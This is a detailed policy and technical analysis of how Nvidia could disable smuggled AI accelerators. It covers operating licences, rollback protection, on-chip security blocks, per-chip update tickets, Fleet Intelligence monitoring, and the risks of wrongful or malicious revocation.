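Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit and 100 bits have to last five years, each licence must cover about 18 days, which is 2.8 × 10^15 cycles at the H100's top speed. At that speed, licences of 10^15 cycles, the paper's example, would use up 100 bits in less than two years.

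| Spare fuse bits | Shortest licence for a five-year life | Clock cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.8 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| 277 | 6.6 days | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | 1.4 × 10^14 |

These figures assume that the chip never loses power. In Petrie's basic design, switching a chip off discards the rest of its current licence, because the meter loses its value. With one fuse bit per licence, an owner who switched the chip off every week would use up 100 bits in under two years, and the chip could never accept another licence. Data-centre GPUs run for long stretches, but owners sometimes have to restart them. For example, Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* (2025) requires a power cycle to activate new GPU firmware.

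Petrie also describes a version that needs no fuses or other permanent record. At each start, the chip generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs it and sends it back. An old reply fails because it contains a different number. But the owner needs a new reply from the regulator at every start. On an isolated network, someone would have to carry the request out and the reply back in.

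An owner who expects revocation can also stockpile unused licences and load them later in the right order, and each will pass the checks. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licences, the regulator require an attestation, signed by the chip, that it has used its earlier ones. If the regulator allowed each chip two spare 18-day licences besides the one in use, a revoked chip could run for up to eight weeks after its last delivery. That is slow compared with cancelling a payment card, but a chip frozen on an old blocklist would keep running indefinitely.

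### The meter and the halt

Petrie leaves more questions open about the meter and the halt than about the cryptography. An attacker might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signal, so the chip could compare several measurements and discard the rest of the licence if they disagreed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other quantities that a chip could measure, including energy, data moved to memory and use of the arithmetic units. It treats which of them to measure, and how to do so securely, as open research questions.

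The firmware must also read the meter often enough and stop the chip once the licence runs out. On an Nvidia GPU, stopping the chip means closing any channels that programs are already using to send it work. Petrie recommends tying the check to an operation that must happen frequently and that the owner can't easily disable. The right operation depends on details of the chip that Nvidia hasn't published.

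In 2024 Petrie roughly estimated that a vendor could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and could have the firmware on chips within a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes research on licences for AI chips as "nascent". It gives Intel On Demand as an example of a licensing system already in commercial use. Intel On Demand unlocks certain functions of a chip after the customer buys a licence, but a customer without a licence still has a working processor.

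### Rollback protection

A licence check has no effect on a chip whose owner keeps firmware from before the check was added. That firmware has no meter and does not require a licence, and its signature is still valid. For the check to work, the chip must reject old releases, which is the purpose of rollback protection.

Rollback protection uses a counter in the chip that can only go up. The counter holds the lowest firmware security version that the chip will accept. Suppose that Nvidia's last firmware without the check has security version 7 and the first with it has version 8. While the counter is at 7, both releases will run. Once it is at 8, the chip rejects version 7 at start-up even though its signature is valid, and the owner cannot lower the counter again.

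Something must run on the chip itself to raise the counter, so it does not rise when Nvidia merely publishes a new release. Petrie proposes that manufacturers raise it in the factory for new chips, and that owners of chips already in use raise it when they first install the new firmware, then prove they have done so with an attestation. Petrie was not sure that current attestation reports include the counter's value, but a vendor could probably add it.

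A smuggler has no reason to cooperate with these measures. Nvidia could make the firmware raise the counter automatically the first time it ran, which would catch owners who installed an update without knowing what it did. But lawful customers could not then go back to an earlier version if the new release was faulty, and the firmware would still have no effect on an owner who never installed it.

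Rollback protection also does not force anyone to update. Petrie warns that a chip will run any release at or above its counter, so a single release with a security hole stays usable indefinitely on every chip last updated before Nvidia fixed the hole. This problem is worse for a blocklist. If a smuggler buys a chip with its counter at 8, the counter prevents a return to version 7 but lets the smuggler stay on version 8, whose blocklist dates from before the chip's revocation.

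Rollback protection and expiring licences depend on each other. An owner can escape the licence check by reinstalling old firmware unless rollback protection prevents it. When a chip has both, the regulator can withhold its next licence until the chip attests to newer firmware and a higher rollback counter. Software that the owner doesn't update then stops working when its last licence runs out.

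### What Nvidia does about old versions

Nvidia's current accelerators have at least some of these mechanisms. Petrie quotes a March 2024 product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100, which says that a controller called the CEC checks the firmware stored on the card before the GPU may start from it. The CEC also implements "rollback protection and key revocation". Key revocation lets it reject everything signed with a retired key. Nvidia's 2022 brief for the H100 PCIe card also lists secure boot with the CEC as a supported feature.

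Petrie infers that the H100 has the hardware features an operating licence needs, because its rollback protection requires secure, permanent memory. This may be too generous, since the quoted passage concerns firmware stored on the card, whereas the GSP firmware comes with the driver and goes through a different check. Nvidia added a way to revoke old firmware during the Turing and Ampere generations, so the GPU may hold a separate counter for the GSP firmware. Without that counter, a licence check in the GSP firmware would be worthless. If the memory Petrie has in mind is in the CEC, it is outside the GPU, where a workshop can reach it more easily.

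The clearest sign of a version limit on Nvidia's AI hardware is a note in Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. It applies to customers running Secure AI, Nvidia's confidential-computing product, on HGX boards, which carry several Hopper GPUs each. Once they have firmware 1.8.0 or later, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". If the hardware rejects the older firmware, Nvidia has already blocked old versions on chips in the field, as a revocation scheme would need to do. But "not supported" could also mean that Nvidia won't help customers who try it. Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2*, a firmware release for the DGX H100 and H200, includes GPU package 1.8.1, so customers who install it have presumably passed this limit.

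Elsewhere, Nvidia treats returning to older firmware as routine. Its DGX B200 guide has a chapter for administrators on forcing a downgrade, which does not mention any counter that might prevent it. The DGX H100 guide has a chapter with the same title. If a downgrade on an H100 server fails, the *Known Issues* page recommends trying again.

The same page, like the one for the B200, lists an exception. From 2026 bundles onwards, a rollback fails for the retimer, a component on the server's data links, which Nvidia calls "a design limitation". Nvidia also does not support downgrading the ConnectX-8 network card's firmware below version 40.45.1020, according to its *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*.

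Nvidia has a good reason to allow downgrades, because some faults take months to appear. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* reports a fix for a bug that made Blackwell GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous running. A customer who found such a bug two months after an update would want to return to the previous version. A revocation scheme that raised the counter with every release would prevent thousands of lawful customers from doing so. Nvidia could limit the harm by raising the counter rarely, perhaps once when it introduces the check and afterwards only for serious security holes.

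### Which chips a new check would cover

How much a new check achieves depends on when Nvidia sold the chip and whether anyone has raised its counter:

| Chip | Can the owner run firmware without the check? | Effect of a blocklist | Effect of an operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold before the check existed | Yes, by never updating | None unless the owner updates | None unless the owner updates |
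| Sold with the check, counter not raised | Yes, by installing an older release that supports the chip | The owner can avoid it | The owner can avoid it |
| Sold with the check, counter raised | Only with a signed build that lacks the check, a bug or a physical attack | Stops the chip only if the owner installs a later list | Stops the chip when its licences run out |

A raised counter matters most for chip models that were on sale before the check, because their owners can return to older firmware. If Nvidia introduced the check with a new generation of chips, every release for that generation could include it, so there would be no older firmware without it. The counter would still help if Nvidia released a build without the check by mistake. It made a similar mistake with an RTX 3060 driver, which only newly made cards rejected.

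Coverage of the chips in use would grow slowly. Suppose that 1,000,000 accelerators are in use when the check appears and that Nvidia sells 500,000 a year afterwards, all with the check and a raised counter. If nobody updates or retires an old chip, the share covered after *t* years is

0.5*t* ÷ (1 + 0.5*t*)

That gives 33% after one year, 60% after three (1,500,000 of 2,500,000 chips) and 71% after five.

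The share of computing power from chips with the check would grow faster, because newer chips are more powerful and sales have been rising. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, the total would be about 12 times as large after three years, and chips with the check would provide 92% of it.

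For a smuggler, though, the number of unprotected chips matters more than either percentage. In this example a million remain after three years, so someone who wants 10,000 needs only one in a hundred. Unprotected chips would probably sell at a premium, which would make smuggling more expensive, and they would gradually fall behind newer models. Accelerators already smuggled into China would stay outside the scheme.

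Lawful owners could reduce the supply of unprotected chips by updating them, because a chip with a raised counter stays protected even if someone later resells it to a smuggler. If owners updated 600,000 of the million old chips, coverage after three years would rise from 60% to 84%, and smugglers would have 400,000 unprotected chips to choose from. According to Nvidia's notes for release 25.12.2, updating the tray that holds the eight GPUs of a DGX H100 takes only about 12 minutes. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to update or make updating a condition of easier approval for future purchases.

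### The CNAS security module

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a broader plan. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date, and that the chip had a current operating licence if the rules required one. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

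Petrie's 2024 design describes the licences in more detail, but it relies on telling owners to update when somebody finds a security hole. With the CNAS module, owners would have to update because a chip with outdated firmware would not run. An offline module cannot detect on its own that Nvidia has published a newer version. The simplest solution would be to write the minimum firmware version into each licence, so that every renewal could also require an update.

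CNAS proposes introducing this in stages. Early licences would come as firmware updates for chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show permanent traces of tampering, and the generations after that would resist tampering. CNAS estimates that leading firms could build the architecture with 18 months to four years of work, since current chips already have some of its components. The hardest part is protection against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, which commercial security features are not usually designed to provide.

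CNAS distinguishes three settings by how hard people will try to break the mechanism, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* defines them. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend more but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A reseller in a third country who expects inspections is probably covert. A data centre in a country whose government rejects the export controls can attack its chips openly, and traces of tampering are useless there because no inspector will look for them. The early stages of the CNAS plan would therefore do more to prevent diversion than to disable chips that have already reached such a country.

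### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a chip relies on one security module or firmware check, an attacker who bypasses it can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls some minor but essential function, such as part of the addition logic or a switch that sends data left or right. If a block has no valid licence, its function stops and the chip's calculations fail. The attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

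Each block handles its licences independently. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority, and the authority returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, raises its allowance, and counts the allowance down as it works. The block stores no secret that an attacker could extract.

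This design has two advantages over a licence in firmware. The check is in the circuits, so installing an old firmware release cannot remove it, and rollback protection is no longer needed. Owners also cannot save up licence files, because each licence can be issued only after the block generates a random number for it. An owner could try to build up a large allowance in advance, but the authority can limit how much it grants, and switching off the chip erases whatever is left.

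The blocks need little space. Petrie puts one at about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. There is also practically no chance that a block will repeat an old random number and so accept an old licence. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 trillion licences. With random numbers of 128 bits, a new number would match one of those with a probability of about 1 in 10^26. (The paper gives a figure ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

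Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block so that one flaw does not unlock the whole chip. Some blocks could replace the random number with a counter made of antifuses, bits that a high voltage sets permanently. About 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. However, the voltage comes from outside the block, and an attacker who cut it off might reuse licences. Others could use no cryptography and instead compare parts of a long secret shared with the authority.

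The design is meant to resist an attacker with a billion-dollar budget who wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips in secret. Petrie argues that voltage glitching, which can defeat a single check, would be very unlikely to defeat thousands of separate ones. Editing the circuits with an ion beam would take thousands of precise cuts on each chip. However, the design fails if some route through the chip avoids all the checks, so auditors would have to examine the physical layout. It also depends on the authority's signing keys. Anyone who stole them could license any number of chips, and if the authority lost every copy, all the chips would stop permanently.

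Running the system would be harder than issuing one licence per chip. The million chips in the example above would need about 23,000 signatures per second. Every restart would require a new exchange with the authority, which is awkward for an isolated data centre. Its operators might also object to sending out unexplained random data, since it could conceal stolen information. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of this data, which is consistent with a chip that has roughly a thousand blocks. A chip with ten thousand blocks would produce 160 kilobytes.

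The design has not been built, and no firmware update can add it to a finished chip. Petrie acknowledges that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to displace older accelerators. Using the sales figures above, if the first such chips took three years to arrive, 2.5 million accelerators would lack security blocks, and it would take another five years for the new chips to match that number.

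## Refusing updates, downloads and support

The mildest way for Nvidia to refuse a revoked chip is to withhold new firmware, drivers and technical support. The chip would keep running with the software it already had.

In July 2025, Nvidia told CNBC that it provides service and support "only to authorized NVIDIA products", according to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition* (2025). *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the company also rules out updates for smuggled GPUs. Little technology enforces this policy so far, because most of Nvidia's software reaches users without anyone checking which chip it is for.

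### How updates reach a data-centre GPU

Nvidia distributes the firmware stored on its servers' hardware in packages through its Enterprise Support Portal. According to Nvidia's guide for the DGX B200, administrators can install a package with a tool called nvfwupd or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. Nvidia requires them to update the firmware of the whole tray, which holds eight GPUs and the switches that connect them, rather than that of a single GPU.

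Drivers and CUDA are much easier to get. Anyone can download them from Nvidia's public website without identifying a GPU or even owning one. The driver package includes the GSP firmware, so that is openly available too. The portal mainly controls access to firmware stored on the hardware, such as the VBIOS.

Dell and other companies that build servers around Nvidia's GPUs also distribute firmware for them, so Nvidia's portal isn't the only source. Dell's *PowerEdge* instructions on GPU firmware send H100 owners to Dell's general support site and mention neither a login nor a support contract. Dell also supplies a separate firmware package for the board that carries the H100s, according to its *PowerEdge* article on failed updates. Lenovo's *GPU problems* directs operators of its GB300 systems to Lenovo's download site for the latest driver. To refuse revoked chips at the point of download,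 Nvidia would need all these companies to check identities too.

### One package for every chip

Even if every download site checked identities, people with smuggled chips could still get firmware, because Nvidia signs each firmware package for a product rather than for an individual chip. Nvidia's *Version 1.0.0*, the notes for the first DGX H100 firmware, lists a signed package named after the type of GPU tray. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists a single GPU-tray package for both the H100 and the newer H200. Every chip of the right model accepts the file, so one customer with a valid login could download it and pass it on to any number of people with smuggled chips.

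An exchange on a Dell forum in June 2024 illustrates how easily such files can be obtained. An H800 owner had found firmware on Dell's support page for the data switches in H100 servers and asked for an H800 version. The H800 is a restricted version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China until the US banned that too in 2023. A Dell moderator replied with a newer H100 release and said the H800 version was not out yet. The owner may well have bought the server lawfully, and the firmware was not for the GPU itself.

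Nvidia could discourage leaks by giving each customer a slightly different, separately signed copy. It could then trace a leaked file to the customer it came from, and nobody could remove the identifying differences without invalidating the signature. This would probably make established companies more careful with their copies, but it would not deter a front company that expects to disappear within a year.

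### Signing an update for one chip

A better remedy is to make each copy of an update work on one chip only. The exchange would go like this:

1. The update server sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed attestation that contains it.
2. The server checks the attestation and looks up the chip's revocation status. If Nvidia has revoked the chip, the server stops here.
3. Otherwise the server signs a ticket, a small file with the chip's identity and a hash of the new firmware.
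4. When the new firmware starts, it checks that the ticket names the chip it is running on. Without a valid ticket it refuses to continue.

The firmware file can stay public. A ticket containing a 384-byte RSA signature, a 48-byte hash and a short identity number takes less than 500 bytes. Staff at an isolated data centre with 10,000 GPUs could carry in all their tickets as one file of under 5 megabytes. A service that made 1,000 signatures per second would need about 17 minutes per release to sign tickets for a million chips.

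The fourth step prevents an approved customer from passing on a package for use on a revoked chip. That would be possible if the server checked the attestation and then sent an ordinary package. With tickets, if the owner of a revoked chip submits the identity of a chip in good standing, the ticket works only on the chip in good standing. The server could therefore issue tickets for an identity number alone, without an attestation, but the attestation is still useful because it shows Nvidia which firmware the chip is running.

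Nvidia could instead encrypt each update so that only the chip requesting it could read it. The chip would create a temporary key pair and include the public key in its attestation, and the server would use that key to encrypt the firmware. Encryption would also make it harder for outsiders to study what a release fixes. But if somebody extracted the decrypted file from one chip, every other chip would accept it, so the design would still need the tickets.

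Tickets could work on H100s already in use. The chip would accept the new firmware because it carries Nvidia's ordinary signature, and the firmware would then require a ticket. An owner could avoid that only by staying on an older release, which is the penalty Nvidia intends. Tickets for the GSP firmware would also restrict new kernel drivers, because each driver release needs the matching firmware. The other ways around a ticket, such as exploiting a bug or glitching the voltage, could defeat any firmware check.

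Repairs complicate the scheme because a lawful owner might replace one GPU in a tray of eight with a second-hand one that turns out to be revoked. Nvidia would then have to withhold the update from the other seven chips as well or leave the tray with mixed versions.

### What per-device signing has done for Apple

Apple has signed iPhone software for individual phones since 2009. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the current process. The phone sends Apple's authorisation server a hash of each part of the new system, a random number, and its ECID, an identifier unique to its processor. If Apple still permits that version, the server adds the ECID and signs the result. At start-up the phone checks that the signature matches both its software and its own ECID. A Mac on the local network can store the update files, but each phone must still contact Apple for its own signature.

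Apple notes in its glossary that the ECID is not secret. It doesn't need to be, because a signature issued for one phone won't work on another.

Per-device signing lets Apple withdraw an old version by no longer signing it. An owner then cannot normally install that version, even with a complete copy from a phone that still runs it. Apple makes this change on its own server, without needing to contact any phone.

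Hobbyists found ways around it. Apple's early replies contained no random number, so people saved the replies for old versions and used them to reinstall those versions later. Apple added the random number with iOS 5 in 2011. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of iPhones from the 4S to the X that Apple could not fix in phones it had already sold. The flaw let someone with physical access to a phone bypass its signature checks.

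The scheme has never forced anyone to update, either. A phone that stays on its original software keeps working, because the signature from its installation does not expire. Most iPhone owners update anyway because they want new features and apps, but the owner of a smuggled GPU may want much less from Nvidia.

### What a frozen cluster would lose

GPUs that miss an update can be left with disruptive bugs, such as the one that made Blackwell GPUs hang after about 60 days. Nvidia traced it to a counter in the VBIOS code that manages NVLink, which adds up the time spent processing messages between GPUs. When many GPUs work on one training run, one hang can stop them all until staff restart the run from its last saved state. According to Nvidia, the part of the update that contains the fix takes only about 10 minutes on a DGX B200.

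A cluster without the fix could still operate if staff restarted its servers regularly. The fault depends on how long the system has been running, so a restart presumably clears the counter. Restarting each server every 50 days, with an hour lost each time, would reduce its running time by less than 0.1%.

Other faults are harder to work around. Some B300 systems had more uncorrectable memory errors than Nvidia expected, which a later firmware release addressed by changing the power-management settings. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* article on disappearing GPUs, Dell released firmware to improve the signals on the server's data links, because poor signals can make a GPU lose its connection. Without these fixes, an owner would have to accept more crashes or stop using the worst machines.

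A company that rents GPUs to strangers badly needs security fixes. They matter less to a laboratory that trains its own models on an isolated network, because it has fewer outsiders to worry about. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists security updates for the GPU tray. One B300 release fixed three vulnerabilities whose catalogue numbers date from 2019 and 2021, so the flaws were public well before Nvidia sold the server.

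Owners of older chips lose less by refusing updates. Nvidia's release 25.12.2 included version 1.8.1 of the GPU-tray package for the DGX H100 and H200. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists version 1.9.0. Release 26.07.2 still has version 1.9.0, and its notes list no fixes for the GPU tray. By July, someone who froze an H100 server at the March release had missed no firmware updates for its GPUs, while a B200 owner who did the same had missed the security updates.

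An owner who later obtains a leaked package may not be able to install it directly. On the DGX B200, an update from an early VBIOS to a recent one can fail unless the administrator first installs an intermediate version. An owner who had skipped several releases might need to find more than one intermediate version.

### How long old software keeps working

CUDA's compatibility rules keep old drivers useful for longer. Since CUDA 11, a program built with any release of a major version can usually run on the oldest driver for that version. CUDA 12.0 came out in December 2022 and CUDA 12.9 in May 2025, so a driver from the end of 2022 could run most programs built with CUDA tools released two and a half years later. The exceptions were programs that used features of newer drivers.

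CUDA 13, released in August 2025, requires a newer driver than earlier versions did. But for data-centre GPUs, Nvidia offers a compatibility package that lets newer CUDA versions run on certain older kernel drivers, because lawful customers also dislike changing their drivers. Nvidia supports its long-term driver branches for three years, so a well-run data centre may be using three-year-old drivers.

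AI frameworks can support old CUDA releases for years. PyTorch offered ready-made builds for CUDA 11.8, released in October 2022, until PyTorch 2.7 in April 2025. PyTorch's source code is public, so an owner can try to build later versions for an old CUDA release, though this becomes harder over time. New language models still consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which old libraries perform well. Some new techniques use number formats that only newer chips support, and no update would add those formats to an H100.

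So a frozen cluster would probably stay convenient to use for two or three years, and usable for perhaps five. Suppose a frozen accelerator falls 5 percentage points further behind an updated one each year. Over four years, it would lose an average of 7.5% of its output. If a working accelerator is worth the $25,000 assumed earlier, the loss is about $1,900, which would reduce what a smuggler could charge but hardly end the trade.

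### Support and repair without Nvidia

Nvidia argues that the lack of support makes smuggled chips a bad purchase. In 2025 a spokesperson called using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically" (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called smuggled chips a "dead end". The Next Web (2026) describes the phrase as strategic because it both reassures Washington and warns off buyers.

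Nvidia does withhold some important support. US law bars it from repairing restricted products in China or supplying replacements there. Elsewhere it usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support* terms end that paid service when the product passes to another party, so a broker can't sell the support contract along with a server.

But other companies have taken over the repairs. Reuters, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, found about a dozen firms in China that repaired advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One fixed up to 500 a month and could test them in a room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month. The firms replace fans and broken parts and diagnose faults in memory and circuit boards. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) also found independent shops that salvage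 valuable components from the dead boards of banned GPUs.

The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair. Industry sources said that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs one. Repairs therefore cost about $280 to $1,400 per GPU per year, which is affordable for a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

The number of repairers may matter more than the price. A dozen firms averaging 350 repairs a month could do about 50,000 a year, enough for 100,000 to 250,000 GPUs at the failure rates above. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that analysts put the number of banned Nvidia GPUs in China at up to 1.5 million in November 2026. Either the repair trade has grown a lot since 2025, or many owners have to wait for repairs or keep spares. The estimate also suggests that Nvidia's warnings have deterred few buyers.

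Repair shops can pass on the packages that Nvidia has signed for everyone, though they can't undo a revocation or write their own firmware fixes. They are well placed to distribute these packages because they see hundreds of machines a month. Requiring a ticket for each individual chip would end that service, but shops would still repair fans and memory.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia can refuse updates to diverted chips only if it knows which chips they are. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, could help identify them. The service was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Customers install an open-source program that sends data on power use, temperature, errors and configuration to a dashboard.

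According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the service can also estimate a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as locating a computer by its internet address. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a request must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because network congestion, as well as distance, can delay it.

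Nvidia's service can check a GPU's identity cryptographically by verifying signed attestations daily or on demand, but Nvidia supports this only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The service monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 without attestation. Their reports come from a program on the owner's machine, so a dishonest owner could falsify them.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. The service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must also join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at one Nvidia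 reseller said the company would promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

The requirement is most useful against a front company that poses as a lawful cloud provider. If its GPUs stop reporting, Nvidia can send an inspector, and the authority can revoke any chips that are missing. Nvidia could also issue update tickets only to chips that report regularly. But someone who already has smuggled chips can choose not to install the program, and the chips will keep running.

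### When withholding updates protects the chip

Nvidia can add a firmware check to existing chips only through an update. If it stops sending updates to revoked chips, it also stops sending them the firmware that could disable them.

Nvidia could instead keep offering updates and include code that shuts down a revoked chip. This would catch careless owners and people who did not know their chip was smuggled. But a careful smuggler would try each release on one server first. If that server stopped, the smuggler would not update the others, so a cluster of a thousand servers would lose only one. Lawful customers who feared a mistaken revocation might also delay their updates, including security fixes.

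A shutdown sent as an update does little more against an informed owner than withholding updates would. Installing it would cost the owner $25,000, but the owner can decline it and lose at most the value of the new software, or about $1,900 per accelerator in the example above.

Nvidia would do better to put the check into ordinary releases that everyone wants, long before it revokes a particular chip. If the check requires an operating licence that Nvidia must keep renewing, Nvidia can refuse all updates to a revoked chip and the chip will still stop working.

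## Whether vendors, buyers and lawmakers would accept it

The scheme can work only if Nvidia writes code that refuses to run revoked chips and ships it to customers who have done nothing wrong, and if those customers keep buying chips that someone else can disable. Nvidia has publicly rejected the idea, and the chip-smuggling bill now close to passing in Congress does not require it.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

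In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exporters of AI chips verify where the chips end up. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited the American proposals for tracking chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely.

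Nvidia published its post against kill switches within a week. It was answering Washington as well as Beijing, since it objected to "pundits and policymakers" who wanted controls that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch is a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile actors could seize to stop every machine that contains the chip. Its examples include hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

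Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government held copies of the keys so that it could decrypt users' communications. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

Nvidia also rejects the comparison between a kill switch and remote wiping on phones, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can leave it off. It likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

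### Which objections apply to a disclosed check

CNAS had addressed the charge of secrecy in its 2024 report, arguing that operating licences for chips require neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. The buyer of a licensed chip would know before paying that it needs regular permission to run, and outside researchers could examine the design. In a scheme like Petrie's, the check uses the chip's identity and running time and doesn't access the customer's data. Nvidia's complaint about users' knowledge therefore doesn't apply, but its complaint about consent is harder to dismiss, because a buyer with no comparable alternative has little choice about the terms.

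If one key controls a million chips, it is a single point of failure, and publishing the design makes it no less dangerous. Nvidia already holds a key of this kind, since someone who stole its firmware-signing key could sign firmware that disabled GPUs and try to get owners to install it. A licence requirement increases the risk because a chip can stop working without its owner installing anything.

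Nvidia has called a kill switch a permanent flaw, which is truer of some designs than others. Nvidia could fix a faulty firmware check with an update, but nobody could fix one in Petrie's security blocks, which are part of the chip's circuits. A check that smugglers cannot remove is also hard for Nvidia to correct.

The Clipper chip is a relevant comparison even for disclosed controls. The government announced the chip publicly and explained that it would hold the keys, although it kept the encryption method classified. Buyers mostly avoided the chip anyway, so disclosure alone evidently did not win them over.

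Clipper's best-known flaw, however, was more like a smuggler removing a check than a hacker seizing a switch. Each encrypted message carried a field that let the government recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from forging it. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could find a false field that passed the checksum, typically after about 65,000 attempts, and then encrypt messages that the government could not read. The flaw gave outsiders no way to read users' messages.

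Nvidia's objection about user control applies fully to a disclosed check. A check that owners could switch off would be useless against smugglers, so no effective design can meet this objection. The objection about scanners and radar is easier to meet, by limiting the check to data-centre accelerators, though hospitals that rent data-centre computing could still be affected.

### How much a wrongful revocation would cost

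Suppose the authority wrongly revokes one chip in every 100,000 each year. A cluster of 16,000 chips can then expect

16,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.16 wrongful revocations a year

or about one every six years. Ordinary faults are far more common. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days, which is equivalent to about 1,000 times a year. Large operators already keep spare chips and restart from saved copies of their work. At the assumed rate, wrongful revocations would add less than 0.02% to their interruptions.

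The average error rate understates the risk because mistakes are likely to come in batches. Investigators trace shipments, so one wrong entry in a shipping record could lead the authority to revoke a whole order. With a million licensed chips in use, a rate of one in 100,000 allows ten errors a year. Wrongly revoking a single order of 1,000 chips would equal 100 years of errors at that rate.

Before turning on refusal, Nvidia could check for errors by having the firmware record which chips it would have stopped. If it ran this test on 300,000 chips for a year and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that the annual error rate was below one in 100,000. That calculation assumes independent errors, so it would be of little use for estimating the risk from a bad shipping record, which could affect many chips at once.

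A rehearsal would also help with a dispute over the Chip Security Act. Trade associations want location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations also oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. Their demand would be more reasonable if it applied to software that refuses revoked accelerators, because a mistaken refusal stops a customer's work, whereas a mistaken location check produces a false alarm for someone to investigate.

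### A stolen or lost key

Under a blocklist scheme, anyone who stole the revocation key could sign a list containing every chip. Machines that fetched the list automatically would refuse to run at their next check. Isolated machines and those with frozen software would keep running, so the attack would hurt well-maintained lawful fleets but not a careful smuggler.

Recovery could be difficult too. To stop owners from reinstalling old lists, the firmware would accept only a list with a higher number than the last. The thief could give the false list the highest possible number, and no genuine list could then replace it. A careful design would limit how much the number could increase from one list to the next.

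Someone who stole a licence key could issue licences to revoked chips but could not use the key to stop lawful ones. Licensed chips stop when new licences fail to arrive, which could happen if the authority lost its key or retired a stolen one before chips could recognise the replacement. Something similar happened to the Firefox browser in May 2019, when Mozilla let a certificate expire by mistake and Firefox disabled nearly all of its users' add-ons until Mozilla sent out a fix.

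The sums involved in a mass refusal are large. If an accelerator earns $2 an hour, stopping a million of them for a week costs

1,000,000 × 168 × $2 = $336 million

If the chance of this were 1% a year, the expected loss would be only $3.36 per chip, which is tiny compared with the chip's price. But customers won't judge the risk by its average, because they would all lose their computing power in the same week, with nowhere else to rent it, and a hostile state could choose when that happened.

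Customers tolerate some risks of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and most of its customers stayed. But those customers were getting protection in return, whereas a lawful owner gets no direct benefit from a revocation check.

### Ways to limit the damage

Each of the following measures reduces some of these risks:

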